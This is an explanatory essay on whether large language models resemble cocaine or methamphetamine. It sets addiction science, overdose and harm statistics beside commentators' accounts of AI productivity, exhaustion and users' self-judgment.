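# Are large language models like cocaine or methamphetamine? The comparison and the evidence on benefit and harm

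## The comparison and the drugs it refers to

Some critics of artificial intelligence compare large language models to hard drugs, usually cocaine and sometimes methamphetamine or opioids. They mean that the tools feel good or raise output for a while, then harm users and the people around them. The comparison circulates mostly as a joke that almost any post about AI makes at least as much sense if "AI" is replaced with "cocaine". Danielle Navarro (2026), in *A cocaine skeptic starts an unwise habit*, quotes the joke beside a popular LinkedIn slogan that AI will not take your job but a person using AI will. She credits the joke only as "Popular everywhere else".

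A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write, answer questions and work through problems in words. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product that uses such a model to answer questions or do tasks for its user.

Navarro works in pharmacometrics, the statistical modelling of how a medicine's dose relates to its effects. For several paragraphs she keeps up the substitution, describing the tech sector's enthusiasm for the productivity gains of cocaine at work and her own doubts about cocaine in an industry that tests medicines. She writes of the pressure to adopt the tools: "If using cocaine is profitable, a company will mandate the use of cocaine." She uses the tools herself, with mixed results. Partway through, she replaces the drug with a chainsaw, which is also dangerous but can be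 handled by a careful person who learns how.

Strictly speaking, the joke is about the posts. A sentence like "your competitors already use it" still makes sense after the swap because it contains no information about the product, and it would make as much sense about spreadsheets. The joke is therefore decent evidence that a lot of writing about AI is empty, but it isn't evidence that AI resembles cocaine. A serious comparison needs more support than that, and several essayists have tried to supply it, mostly by likening the models to performance drugs, which people take to work longer or better and not only for pleasure. Whether they succeed depends partly on what the drugs do, and common beliefs about that are wrong in a few ways that matter here.

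### What the drugs do in the body

Dopamine is a chemical that certain nerve cells release to signal to their neighbours. Normally a protein called the dopamine transporter pumps it back into the cell that released it, which ends the signal. Cocaine binds to this pump and blocks it, so dopamine builds up in the gap between the cells, according to Harrison's *Psychostimulants*, a chapter of a medical manual. Cocaine also raises levels of two related chemicals, norepinephrine and serotonin. Methamphetamine is an amphetamine, a type of drug that interferes with the same pump, according to the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development. Amphetamines also enter the nerve cell and make the pump run backwards, pushing dopamine out.

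The user briefly feels more energetic and alert, and their heart beats faster. The *Overdose Prevention Data Channel*, a data site of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists stroke, heart attack, trouble controlling body temperature and mental health problems among the serious effects of stimulants.

How quickly cocaine reaches the brain makes a large difference to its effects. People snort cocaine powder or dissolve it in water and inject it into a vein. Crack is a smokable form of cocaine, and smoking it carries the drug to the brain quickly. The high is intense and short, and Harrison's attributes part of the drug's addictive potential to this.

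Opioids include heroin, fentanyl and prescription painkillers such as oxycodone. They attach to opioid receptors, proteins on nerve cells to which the body's own painkilling chemicals also attach. They dull pain and bring calm, and high doses can stop a person's breathing. Someone who calls an AI assistant "cocaine" is usually complaining about work, speed and false energy. "Opioid" would suit a complaint about comfort, which needs different evidence.

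### Tolerance, withdrawal and addiction

Tolerance means needing more of a substance to get the same effect. Withdrawal means the symptoms that appear when a dependent user stops. Addiction here means use that a person cannot control and that continues despite serious harm to them.

For much of the twentieth century, researchers combined these three into one account of drug use. In this account, people start taking a drug because it is pleasant, tolerance reduces the pleasure, and they keep taking the drug to avoid withdrawal. Opponent-process theory formalized this by proposing that each dose triggers a pleasant process and then an unpleasant one that returns mood to its starting point. With repeated doses, the unpleasant process grows stronger and lasts longer, while the pleasant one stays the same.

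Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, list facts that this account cannot easily explain. Nicotine is not strongly pleasurable, yet people become addicted to it. Cocaine causes only weak withdrawal. One study they cite followed people for 28 days after they stopped taking cocaine and found modest, fairly short-lived symptoms and no lasting disturbance of mood. People also relapse months or even years after detoxification, when they have no withdrawal left to escape.

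Cocaine itself causes fairly weak withdrawal, so an AI assistant could still be like cocaine even if nobody suffers withdrawal when the assistant goes offline.

### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed their own account of addiction in 1993. It distinguishes wanting a thing from liking it. Liking is the pleasure of having the thing, while wanting is the pull towards it, often triggered by a cue such as the sight of a pipe or the street where a dealer lives. In ordinary life the two occur together so reliably that people hardly notice the difference.

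The evidence for separating wanting from liking began with rats. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, so an observer can judge from their faces whether they like it. After experimenters destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, rats never again ate, drank or sought any reward on their own, but they still licked their lips when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Berridge had expected them to stop enjoying sugar, since most researchers in the 1980s thought the brain used dopamine to produce pleasure. The reverse experiment was consistent with this result, as stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without any sign that they enjoyed it more.

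The second part of the theory is sensitization, the opposite of tolerance, in which some effects of a drug grow with repeated use. Repeated, intermittent doses of an addictive drug can leave the dopamine system over-reactive to the drug and its cues for months or years after the person stops. This happens in some people and not in others, depending on genes, sex, past stress and the setting in which they took the drug. The theory is that, because dopamine drives wanting, a sensitized person wants the drug more and more, in bursts set off by cues, while liking stays flat or declines.

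In one experiment in their review, cocaine users could press either of two buttons. One sent a very low dose of cocaine into a vein, and the other sent saline. The dose was too low to produce any feeling or any measurable change in the heart. The users reported that both buttons were worthless, and many insisted that they had sampled the two equally, but the record of their presses showed that they had chosen the cocaine. People can evidently be wrong about what they are drawn to, which is one reason to treat users' accounts of their drug or software habits with some care.

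The theory calls for some caution because the researchers who proposed it are here reviewing their own work, and much of the early evidence came from animals. Its central split between wanting and liking does have support in people. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review of the brain systems behind emotion, reports that drugs which block dopamine receptors lower people's stated wish for more cocaine, heroin or food but leave their ratings of the pleasure unchanged. The same review treats the split as an exception that mostly appears when something interferes with the dopamine system, since people normally want things because they are rewarding. Other addiction researchers, including Nora Volkow and George Koob, put more emphasis on a dulled reward system and the distress that comes with it.

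The distinction between wanting and liking helps to judge whether AI use resembles drug use. Frequent use and enthusiasm prove little. When a person opens an assistant forty times a day, likes what it does and gets work out of it, wanting and liking go together, as they usually do. Use would be drug-like if someone felt a growing pull towards the tool while enjoying it less and getting less from it, and had tried to cut down and failed.

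### How many users become dependent

The best-known figures do not support cocaine's reputation for addicting almost everyone who tries it. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) used a large national survey of US adults to estimate how likely a person who had ever used a drug was to become dependent on it. Dependence is a clinical diagnosis given to people who have enough symptoms from a list that includes tolerance, withdrawal and failed attempts to stop. It overlaps heavily with addiction but is not quite the same. The sample included 2,259 cocaine users, 28,907 drinkers and 15,918 nicotine users.

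Over a lifetime, 20.9 percent of people who try cocaine would become dependent on it, close to the 22.7 percent for alcohol. The figure was 67.5 percent for nicotine and 8.9 percent for cannabis.

People who become dependent on cocaine tend to do so sooner after first use than those who become dependent on alcohol or nicotine. Drug Policy Facts, a collection of research extracts, quotes the same study's estimates of the risk of dependence within ten years of first use: 14.8 percent for cocaine, 11.0 percent for alcohol and 15.6 percent for nicotine. Roughly seven in ten of the people who ever become dependent on cocaine therefore do so within a decade, compared with about half for alcohol and under a quarter for nicotine.

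These numbers include everyone who ever used the drug, even once, and they depend on what people remember years later. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (2016) identifies both limitations as typical of this research and looks instead at people who had used a drug weekly in the past year. A rate among everyone who has tried a drug is a different measure from a rate among weekly users, so anyone comparing a rate of "AI addiction" with the cocaine figure has to say which they mean. Surveys of chatbot users tend to reach people who already use chatbots a good deal.

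Robinson and Berridge cite a range of 25 to 40 percent for the share of people who try heroin and become addicted, which is higher than for cocaine but still a minority.

### How many people die

The comparison sounds most out of proportion when it comes to deaths. The CDC estimates that 69,973 people died of drug overdoses in the United States in 2025, almost 14 percent fewer than the year before (*U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025*, 2026). ACDIS's *U.S. drug overdose deaths fall for third straight year in 2025* gives the full breakdown by drug, which follows.

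| Drug involved | Deaths in 2024 | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids of all kinds | 55,296 | 44,564 |
| Psychostimulants, including methamphetamine | 29,852 | 26,181 |
| Cocaine | 22,397 | 19,581 |

U.S. overdose deaths have continued to fall. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) gives an estimate of nearly 68,000 for the year to March 2026, though deaths rose in 430 counties.

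The three rows for 2025 add up to about 90,000, some 20,000 more than the number of people who died, because a death involving several drugs counts under each. *Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Stimulants*, a CDC report covering January 2021 to June 2024, found that 59.0 percent of all overdose deaths involved a stimulant, including 43.1 percent that also involved an opioid and 15.9 percent that did not. Most "cocaine deaths" and "methamphetamine deaths" in those years were therefore partly opioid deaths, often involving fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin that may be mixed into other drugs without the buyer knowing.

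Green (2026), in *Cocaine deaths are up in many states, despite Trump's claims*, points out that the CDC does not publish provisional 2025 counts for single substances, so we cannot tell from them how many deaths were due to cocaine alone. She also found that cocaine-involved deaths rose in 13 states in 2025 even as the national figure fell. Over the longer term, deaths involving cocaine rose from 4,681 in 2011 to 29,449 in 2023, and those involving methamphetamine and similar drugs rose from 2,266 to 34,855.

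These overdose figures show how serious the harm from cocaine and methamphetamine is. They do not describe a mechanism that anyone could look for in large language models, because an overdose is a poisoning and software cannot poison anyone.

### Scoring the harm

A drug can ruin a household without killing anyone in it, so deaths are only part of the harm. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) is the best-known attempt to put all kinds of drug harm on one scale. It describes a one-day workshop where the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs and two invited experts scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria.

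Nine of the criteria concern harm to the user, including death, dependence, mental impairment and the loss of relationships. The other seven concern harm to others, such as injury, crime, family trouble and economic cost. The panel scored each drug on each criterion from 0 for no harm to 100 for the most harmful drug. It then weighted the criteria by importance, and a drug's overall score is the weighted average of its scores.

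*Drug harms in the UK* gave alcohol the highest overall harm score, 72. Heroin scored 55, crack 54, methamphetamine 33 and powder cocaine 27. The order changes when the score is split into harm to users and harm to others. Crack (37), heroin (34) and methamphetamine (32) scored highest for harm to users, while alcohol (46), heroin (21) and crack (17) scored highest for harm to others. Subtracting these figures from the overall scores gives alcohol 26 for harm to users and methamphetamine about 1 for harm to others.

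That last figure looks implausibly low to anyone who knows a town with a methamphetamine problem. The method's main weakness is that its scores mix up how bad a drug is with how many people take it. Few people in Britain used methamphetamine in 2010, so there was little harm to others to observe, whereas alcohol was legal, cheap and widely available. When Yvonne Bonomo and colleagues ran a similar exercise for Australia in 2019, alcohol again came first, but crystal methamphetamine came second and scored 24 for harm to others. The drug was the same, but it was far more common in Australia, and a different panel scored it.

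The weights are the other weak point. They come from the judgement of a small group of people, and they determine the result. Crack would rank first if only harm to users counted, while alcohol would rank first by a wide margin if only harm to others did, and neither ranking would be factually wrong. The single number is therefore of rather little use, but the distinction between harm to users and harm to others is worth keeping for language models. A product that slightly harms each of a billion users, or the people around them, could still do great harm in total, and a ranking by harm per user would not show this.

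### The same drugs as medicine

Doctors prescribe close relatives of all these drugs, and some of the drugs themselves. Adderall, a common treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, is a mixture of amphetamines. Methamphetamine itself is licensed for the same condition in the United States, though doctors rarely use it. Oxycodone and hydrocodone relieve severe pain. Surgeons still apply cocaine inside the nose to numb the tissue and narrow the blood vessels.

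Outcomes differ greatly with dose, route and setting. Robinson and Berridge cite a figure of under 4 percent for patients who develop problematic use after receiving opioids for pain, while 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted. Medical care doesn't explain all of that gap, because people who try heroin differ from surgical patients in many ways before they take any drug. Cocaine is a clearer example, since powder and crack deliver the same active molecule, but the British panel gave crack twice the harm score of powder.

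The phrase "like cocaine" is imprecise because a surgeon's use of cocaine, snorting it at a party and smoking crack have very different consequences. The slogan refers to smoking crack, or at least to snorting cocaine. Defenders of language models can say that an assistant under sensible rules is closer to a prescription drug. Critics can answer that most people who use an assistant have no prescriber, no fixed dose and nobody checking on them.

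### Five claims about language models

Behind the joke there are five separate claims, and a drug can satisfy some of them and fail others. Nicotine makes two-thirds of its users dependent without giving them much pleasure. Amphetamine at a prescribed dose can bring a real and lasting benefit. The same could be true of language models, so each claim needs its own evidence:

1. People use language models for the feeling that they get from them, more than for anything the models help them to do.
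2. The benefit is illusory or brief: users believe that they work faster or better, and a measurement by someone else would show little gain, or a gain that soon fades.
3. Use becomes compulsive, so that people carry on when they want to stop and when it is plainly hurting them.
4. Use damages the user, through lost skills, worse judgement or worse mental health.
5. Use damages other people, who bear costs that they did not choose.

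## The case that language models act like a performance drug

Most people who argue for the comparison at length accept that AI assistants help with work. They argue that the tools do harm later, and they explain why people would keep using them anyway. This makes their case much harder to dismiss than the joke.

### A drug that suits the economy

Sergio Visinoni, who advises software companies, needed a custom formula in Amplitude, a tool for analysing how customers use a product. He asked its built-in AI assistant instead of reading the documentation, but the assistant kept suggesting things Amplitude could not do. He eventually gave up on the assistant, read the documentation for twenty minutes, and had the formula working two minutes later. In *Is GenAI Digital Cocaine?* (2025), Visinoni asks why he had tried the assistant first.

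His answer draws on *Zero Zero Zero*, a book about the cocaine trade by the Italian writer Roberto Saviano. In Visinoni's retelling, cocaine differs from heroin and cannabis because it improves the user's performance. It lets people work longer, sleep less and feel limitless, which a competitive economy rewards. He calls it "the system's drug". The user's mind declines only after the economy has benefited from the work, and someone else on cocaine will outperform anyone who stops.

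Saviano told Publishers Weekly, in *Writing Under Armed Guard*, that people with frenetic work schedules are cocaine's main users. His book opens with a list of people in the reader's life who might take it, including the boss, the oncologist and the waiters at a wedding, according to a review by Ed Vulliamy. The list isn't a survey, and feeling limitless is different from getting more done. Visinoni blurs this distinction, writing first that chatbots make people more productive and later that they make people "feel more productive".

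He then applies the idea to AI, arguing that a chatbot lets a person produce more documents per hour, much as cocaine lets a person work more hours. Either way, the employer gets more output for the money. He says the later harm is a loss of thinking ability, which he compares to a muscle wasting without exercise. He admits that the studies he relies on show only correlations. He also rejects the idea of a conspiracy, since greed and ordinary incentives are enough to explain what he sees. He thinks those incentives separate AI from television and video games, which people have also accused of rotting the brain, because employers don't gain when their staff watch more television.

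Visinoni's Amplitude story is about a habit, and it fits this thesis badly because the assistant didn't help him even in the short run. The thesis depends on cases where the assistant succeeds, and Visinoni does say that even a working formula would have left him with a shallower understanding of the tool. He still uses generative AI, but more cautiously. He reckons he could have published about a dozen shallow AI-assisted articles in the time this one took him.

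### Employers and rivals

In *Aimphetamine*, Marcus Raitner (2026) puts more weight on employers, who pay for the tools, set up leaderboards for the keenest users and tell hesitant staff to adapt or make way for someone who will. Users report getting through days of drudgery in minutes, and they feel more confident than their experience justifies. Raitner lists harms too, including the mental exhaustion that heavy users report, which the Harvard Business Review described as "brain fry". Raitner also cites a study in which doctors who had got used to working with AI became worse at colonoscopies without it.

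Raitner then asks what we would do if AI were a pill with the same effects. He thinks we would forbid employers to require it, keep it away from children, set rules for its use at work and negotiate international limits. The thought experiment shows a difference in the burden of proof, since a drug company has to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before selling it and a software company usually doesn't have to do the same for its product. It isn't evidence that AI has the effects Raitner describes.

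In his subtitle, he tells readers that they are dependent rather than more productive, though he grants in the essay that AI has "real benefits". In the dependence he describes, people do worse without the tool once they are used to it. Accountants depend on spreadsheets in much the same way, and few people would call that an addiction.

Students have come up with the drug comparison on their own. Jin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *High heels, compass, spider-man, or drug?*, asked 277 international postgraduates in the United Kingdom for a metaphor for what generative AI did in their academic writing. The students gave 53 different ones. The researchers sorted these into four groups: technical support, help with developing a text, transformation of the work, and threat. They checked the metaphors against screenshots of the students' actual use, and they interviewed 24 of the students in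 depth, according to Scientific American's *Is ChatGPT a Drug?*

The students' most common metaphor for AI as a threat was a drug, especially an addictive one. One student compared AI to steroids in sport, because "no one wants to fall behind because they do not use it". Most students, however, saw AI as transformative. All of them already used ChatGPT-4, which then required a paid subscription, so the study left out anyone who had quit or refused to use it. The study shows that some users find the drug comparison natural, which is weak evidence that the comparison is correct.

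The steroids remark is the most useful of the metaphors because it contains an argument. Suppose that two colleagues want the same promotion, which is worth V to each of them. It goes to whoever produces more, and a tie gives them equal chances. Using AI raises a worker's output but costs that worker c later on. A worker can then expect the following:

| | The rival abstains | The rival uses AI |
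|---|---|---|
| The worker abstains | V/2 | 0 |
| The worker uses AI | V − c | V/2 − c |

If c is less than V/2, each colleague does better by using AI, whatever the other does. Both therefore use it and end up with V/2 − c each, although they would each have had V/2 if neither had used it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises without either colleague having a craving or making a mistake, and both would welcome a rule that stopped them from using AI.

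The trap depends on a fixed prize, such as a single promotion or gold medal, but a lot of work is not a contest of this kind. If AI also lets each colleague do more useful work and keep a share of its value, g, then both end up with V/2 + g − c, which is better than before whenever g is larger than c. So the argument from rivals holds only if the later cost exceeds what users keep.

### Productive and exhausted

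One possible harm is exhaustion. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas School of Business at Berkeley, studied 200 employees at an American technology company from April to December 2025. Workers using AI kept several tasks going at once, such as writing code by hand while AI produced another version. They felt they had momentum, but they were constantly switching attention and checking results. Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding* reports that many said they were doing more at once and felt more pressure than before they used AI.

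Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, writes in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) that he often runs two or three projects in parallel and gets a lot done, but that an hour or two of this uses up nearly all his mental energy for the day. He knows people who are losing sleep because they can't resist "just one more prompt".

In *LLMs are a helluva drug I guess*, Marco von Ballmoos (2026) replies that Willison sounds like someone who is twice as productive on cocaine but can work only a quarter of the day and feels awful. Working at twice the normal rate for a quarter of the normal time would produce half a normal day's work. This is parody, since Willison gave no such figures, but output per hour can rise while output per day falls, and timing a single task would not show the daily decline.

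Von Ballmoos calls the sleepless prompting "addictive behavior", but concedes that programming was like this long before language models. He spent much of his early twenties programming day and night, until he learned that a problem left until morning often takes five minutes to solve. If he is right, some of the pull comes from programming itself, and language models have only changed its form. He also notes that "too powerful to control" is a classic sales pitch. He trusts that Willison is sincere, but he doesn't trust the sincerity of people whose stock options gain value when others believe the claim. People who compare language models to cocaine tend to forget that the comparison can flatter the product.

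Some of the extra output may be worth little. In another post, Willison says he relates to David Wilson, a developer who listed more than sixteen projects he had started with AI tools. Wilson had meant to build few of them. He would typically ask for a quick script and an hour later have something else, usually with his original problem unsolved.

### Whether users can judge for themselves

A defender of the tools can answer that experienced people find them helpful and ought to know. The programmer who writes under the name Glyph argues that they may not know, partly because of how memory works. Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, compares the time a task takes with AI to the time it takes without:

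FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

W is the time spent writing a prompt, and I is the wait for an answer. C is the time spent checking the answer, and E is the price of the tool converted into working time. P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the time a person would take unaided. If the result is above 1, the tool wastes time.

Glyph gives the example of a task that takes 45 minutes without AI. Each attempt with AI takes five minutes of writing, one of waiting and five of checking, and costs almost nothing. If one in two attempts succeeds, the expected time with AI is 0.49 of the time without it, or roughly half. The fraction rises to 0.98 if one in four succeeds, and to 1.22 if one in five does, which means the task takes longer with AI than without it.

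People who estimate P and C from memory are likely to overestimate how much time the tool saves, because ten wasted minutes are easier to forget than a prompt that does four hours' work. Someone who spent six hours on failed prompts before that success has lost two hours but may remember saving four. If a user believes that half of all attempts succeed but only a fifth do, then with Glyph's figures the user will think the tool halves the time a task takes, when it actually adds 22 percent.

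The formula can also show a large advantage for the tool. If a person would need eight hours for the job and the other figures stayed the same, the tool would save time even if it succeeded only once in forty attempts. But checking a job of that size would take far longer than five minutes, so the result depends heavily on how checking time grows with the length of the job.

Glyph made a bolder claim in March 2026, in a thread that begins *I wish I could recommend this piece more*. The piece was by the writer Cory Doctorow, who had called it "nuts" to deny the experiences of programmers who like the tools. Doctorow had earlier praised Glyph's argument about wasted time as "extremely compelling" on his blog, Pluralistic. Glyph answered that "you must dismiss all experiences of LLM users", including one's own, and rely on measurement as a pilot in fog relies on instruments. Glyph's reason was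 that the tool may impair the judgment a person would use to assess it, much as alcohol impairs drivers' judgment of their own driving.

Glyph says that respected people in technology have taken risks with language models that they never took with any other tool in decades-long careers. Glyph also cites an experiment in which AI writing suggestions shifted people's opinions even when they didn't use the suggested text. The last observation is personal. Glyph has ADHD, loses track of time easily and uses an app to record it. The app recorded sessions with AI tools long enough to suggest deep absorption, but Glyph remembered only "dull frustration". That looks a little like the wanting without liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction, although it is one person's experience.

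None of this shows that users in general have lost the ability to judge whether a tool works. A shift in opinion is different from losing that ability, and Glyph's colleagues may have taken risks out of enthusiasm or because a manager pressed them. If we dismiss users' reports, we have to dismiss their reports of exhaustion as well as success. And if every contented user counted as another victim, nothing could refute the theory. Glyph avoids this last problem in a January 2026 post by asking people with good experiences to explain how they correct for bias and to measure what they can, without demanding controlled trials.

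Glyph compares language models to poisons, including the radium paint that made watch dials glow and poisoned the workers who applied it, but never mentions cocaine. Glyph grants that no study has shown the models to be a "brain poison" and that the sceptics in Glyph's own circle may skew the picture. Glyph also knows at least two people who use the models all the time and seem unharmed. They appear slightly more productive, their code looks normal, and Glyph can't tell what they do differently. Some drug users also escape harm, so these two people don't refute the argument. But they do mean that at most some users have impaired judgment, and nobody knows what share.

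### The strongest version

The best form of the comparison combines these writers' points:

1. AI assistants raise the output that employers, clients and teachers can see.
2. Regular use has costs for the user that mostly arrive later, such as lost skill or exhaustion.
3. Users judge the gain and the cost badly, so experience doesn't warn them in time.
4. Employers and schools reward visible output relative to rivals, and some employers demand AI use, so people who abstain lose out.
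5. For many users, the later cost is larger than the share of the gain that they keep.
6. Society should restrict any product with these properties, whether it is a chemical or a program.

Many people will therefore use AI assistants in ways that harm them, as they might use a performance drug. Good sense alone won't prevent this, so employers, schools and sellers need rules.

The first four premises are factual claims that measurement could confirm or refute. The fifth is partly factual, but it also depends on a judgment about how much a lost skill matters to someone who may never need it again. The sixth is a value judgment. A person could accept the other five and still hold that adults are free to make bad bargains.

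None of the writers defends all six premises. Visinoni supplies most of the first, second and fourth, Glyph the third, and Raitner the sixth. Glyph doubts that the tools raise productivity at all, and worried in *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now* (2025) that they might work just "ambiguously enough to fool the executives long-term". That would be enough for the first premise, which concerns only the output that others can see.

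The argument is therefore stronger if the tools are useful. A useless tool would give rivals no advantage, so nobody would lose by refusing it. Someone who replies that AI doubled their output supports the first premise. A better reply would be that the later harms are small, or that users keep enough of the gain to outweigh them.

The argument also doesn't depend on craving, because competition and employers' demands keep people using the tools. In 2025 Glyph took executives' orders to use AI as a sign that most people wouldn't use it otherwise. Crack users don't need such orders, but the orders fit the comparison to a performance drug quite well.

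### The weaker version

Other critics think users are chasing a high. *Another Person's Haiku*, by a writer in long-term sobriety, describes each use of AI as a "hit" that is instant, tiny and less rewarding over time, but still addictive. Jackson, in *why I am AI sober*, calls AI an "addictive substance" and says companies design it to create dependence, a claim about intent that Visinoni avoids.

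This version is true only if people use AI mainly for the feeling and then lose control of their use. It is easier to challenge because anyone who uses an assistant reluctantly and gets useful work from it is a counterexample. Even the sober writer's example comes from work, where colleagues praised some AI-made suggestions for video edits.

It also leaves little room for moderation. Emily Weinstein, a technology researcher at Harvard, told Scientific American that people who think of social media as crack will find it hard to discuss moderate use. The performance-drug comparison allows that discussion, because doctors and patients already discuss the dose of a prescription stimulant.

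## The case that the comparison is wrong, or right only for some users

People who reject the drug comparison usually begin by arguing that an AI assistant helps people produce things that last, such as a repaired program or a translated letter, while a high does not. They conclude that an assistant is a tool and that we should judge it by what people make with it. Other critics accept that the comparison fits some users and products, but think cocaine is the wrong thing to compare them with.

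### Judging the work

In Pluralistic's *Three more AI psychoses* (2026), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow defends the tool view, though he is critical of the industry. He calls the AI boom a stock swindle and believes that bosses buy chatbots to fire people whose jobs the chatbots can't do. But he thinks critics are wrong to treat the technology itself as exceptionally evil. Investors keep paying only while they believe AI is exceptional, he argues, so critics who call it exceptionally evil help the industry sell it. Doctorow prefers to call AI a normal technology, a phrase that is also the title of a paper by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Prospect contrasts with the field's "AI prophets".

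A normal technology is useful if people find good uses for it, whoever built it. The skilled programmers Doctorow knows treat AI as one more plugin, like a syntax checker or a debugger, and he thinks it "nuts" to deny their experience. (Glyph replied that he was relying on their own reports.)

Doctorow blames much of the harm on who controls the tool. A hobbyist may choose an automated soldering machine for repairs too fine for human hands, while workers on an assembly line of the same machines must keep up with a pace their boss sets at the limit of their endurance. This lack of control could explain some of the exhaustion among employees who use AI, but it doesn't explain why Simon Willison, who works for himself, runs out of mental energy after an hour or two of parallel projects.

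A bigger problem with judging the tool by its product is that performance drugs also leave products that last after the drug wears off. Merritt, in *Ride the Lightning*, recalls taking half of a friend's Ritalin pill at university, concentrating for six hours and getting an A+ for the homework. Pointing to the product is therefore a good reply to critics who think users are chasing a high, but a weak one to those who think AI raises output now and does damage later.

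A stimulant acts only through the person who takes it, but an assistant can write a program that anyone can test without knowing how the user felt. Even if users can't judge their own gains, someone else can at least check whether the program runs.

Molly White, a software engineer known for criticizing cryptocurrency, raised the point in her 2024 essay *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* that a program that runs may still not be worth having. She had ChatGPT write a short script to convert a list of blogs from one file format to another, and it worked once she filled in the file's location. Claude flagged eight problems in a draft newsletter, of which four were her mistakes and a fifth was a real error inside a quotation. She compared the tools to a sometimes sloppy intern, which was fair in 2024 but is out of date for coding agents now.

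White's objections have held up better over time. She asks whether two people could skip an email if one uses AI to write it and the other uses AI to read it. Even if the AI works well for both, neither gains much. She also concluded that the tools' modest benefits didn't justify the electricity use, the badly paid work of labelling training data, the lost jobs and the disinformation. She accepts that the tools help their users but objects to their effects on everyone else. She thinks critics who call AI useless lose readers who have found it useful. Doctorow would answer that the bubble causes most of the environmental harm, because nobody would worry about a couple of big data centres at a national laboratory.

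Doctorow narrowed his own defence in July 2026, arguing in Pluralistic's *Discernment* that chatbots help only people who know enough to spot bad output. He has written more than thirty books, and he uses a chatbot running on his own computer to catch typos. He estimates that the AI in Microsoft Word makes about one good suggestion for every hundred bad ones, and says accepting even a tenth of them would make his work significantly worse. He wouldn't ask a chatbot to explain higher mathematics, and he thinks asking students to learn from one is dangerous.

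That rule is a little too strict, since someone who can't program can still see whether a script has renamed their holiday photos correctly. But it means Doctorow's defence covers experts working in their own fields, who are a small share of chatbot users. Even experts may stop checking. Willison's "golden rule" was not to commit code he couldn't explain to somebody else, but *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes his later worry that the line is blurring as coding agents become more reliable. Checking less is sensible if the agents have improved enough, but someone who has stopped checking can't easily tell whether they have.

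### Navarro's results

Danielle Navarro opens her post with the cocaine joke, then describes what happened when she used coding agents on her own open-source projects. This is one person's account, and she didn't time her work, but she reports successes although she disliked the tools beforehand.

The best result came from emaxnls, her package for the statistical language R. It fits Emax models, which describe how an effect rises with exposure to a medicine and then levels off. The package handled only continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, and someone wanted to use it for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient responded.

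Least squares, the usual method, finds the curve with the smallest total squared error and gives every observation the same weight. Equal weights are wrong for yes-or-no outcomes because the variance depends on the chance of a response, p. The variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.9, so some observations should get more weight than others. The right weights depend on the curve, which is unknown. Iteratively reweighted least squares therefore fits a curve, calculates the weights from it, and repeats both steps until the curve stops changing.

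Navarro had put off writing this because she didn't have time. The agent wrote it quickly, mostly by copying the conventions of her existing code, and she stopped it from making a few silly design choices. In *A cocaine skeptic starts an unwise habit* she says that it "really worked", although she was still checking it before release. Navarro wanted to stop other researchers from getting wrong answers, which counts against the claim that people use the models for the feeling. Her experience also counts against the claim that the benefit is illusory, but less strongly, because she hadn't finished checking the code.

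She also had an agent move her 800-page statistics textbook to a newer publishing system and correct the author's name and pronouns, which dated from before her transition. She had wanted this done for years but found the old text too painful to edit by hand. Some of the benefit was emotional, but her relief came from having a finished, corrected book that anyone can now read.

Then she tried "vibe coding", in which the agent makes most of the decisions and the human may not understand the code. She gave it a half-written package, erplots, for drawing charts of how patients respond to a medicine. For a good while it made reasonable choices, and it introduced a design idea she wished she had thought of. Later, the files describing the project's purpose to the agent gradually stopped matching what she wanted. The agent lost track of why it had built one of its functions and was about to add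 an unnecessary one when she stepped in. She stopped the experiment and started cleaning up.

This supports the claim that the benefit can be brief, since the early progress led to repair work. It doesn't support the claim about compulsion, because she felt a kind of vertigo, hated it and quit. A user who couldn't read the code might have stopped a day earlier and reported success.

The prose was worse. Claude couldn't write a few acceptable paragraphs for the textbook, even with all 800 pages of it to imitate. It could fill in routine documentation, but it wrote half-decent technical documents only after Navarro had painstakingly guided it through one complete example. A failure like this doesn't make the benefit illusory if the user notices it, as Navarro did, but other users may not. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), Rachel Thomas, who works at an AI company, describes a leading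 AI researcher whose blog she had enjoyed for ten years. He believed his AI-written posts were as good as his old ones and much faster to produce, but she found them so much less readable that she couldn't finish them.

Navarro noticed that once the assistant was on, it felt convenient to use everywhere, so she blocked it from her blog and keeps it out of her art. She calls her spending on AI that month "insane" but expects it to be a one-off, because she was clearing a backlog. A month is too short to show whether her limits will last, but she has kept to them so far. Her results don't test the claim that use erodes skill. They also have no bearing on her complaint that companies built the technology on "theft and exploitation", which concerns how they got their training data.

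### Alcohol, stimulants, gambling and junk food

Emily Weinstein objects that the crack label makes moderate use hard to discuss, but she told Scientific American that drug and cigarette metaphors are in some ways apt for social media, since apps can be addicting and often target teenagers. Her broader objection is that any single metaphor obscures part of the issue.

Her objection to "crack" is about the label's effect on a conversation, but a label can be unhelpful and still true. If AI assistants did to most users what crack does to heavy users, moderation would be bad advice. Her objection is persuasive only if many people can use the product moderately without much harm. That is true of alcohol, gambling and junk food, and of prescription stimulants for many patients, which is why people who find the cocaine comparison too crude use these comparisons instead.

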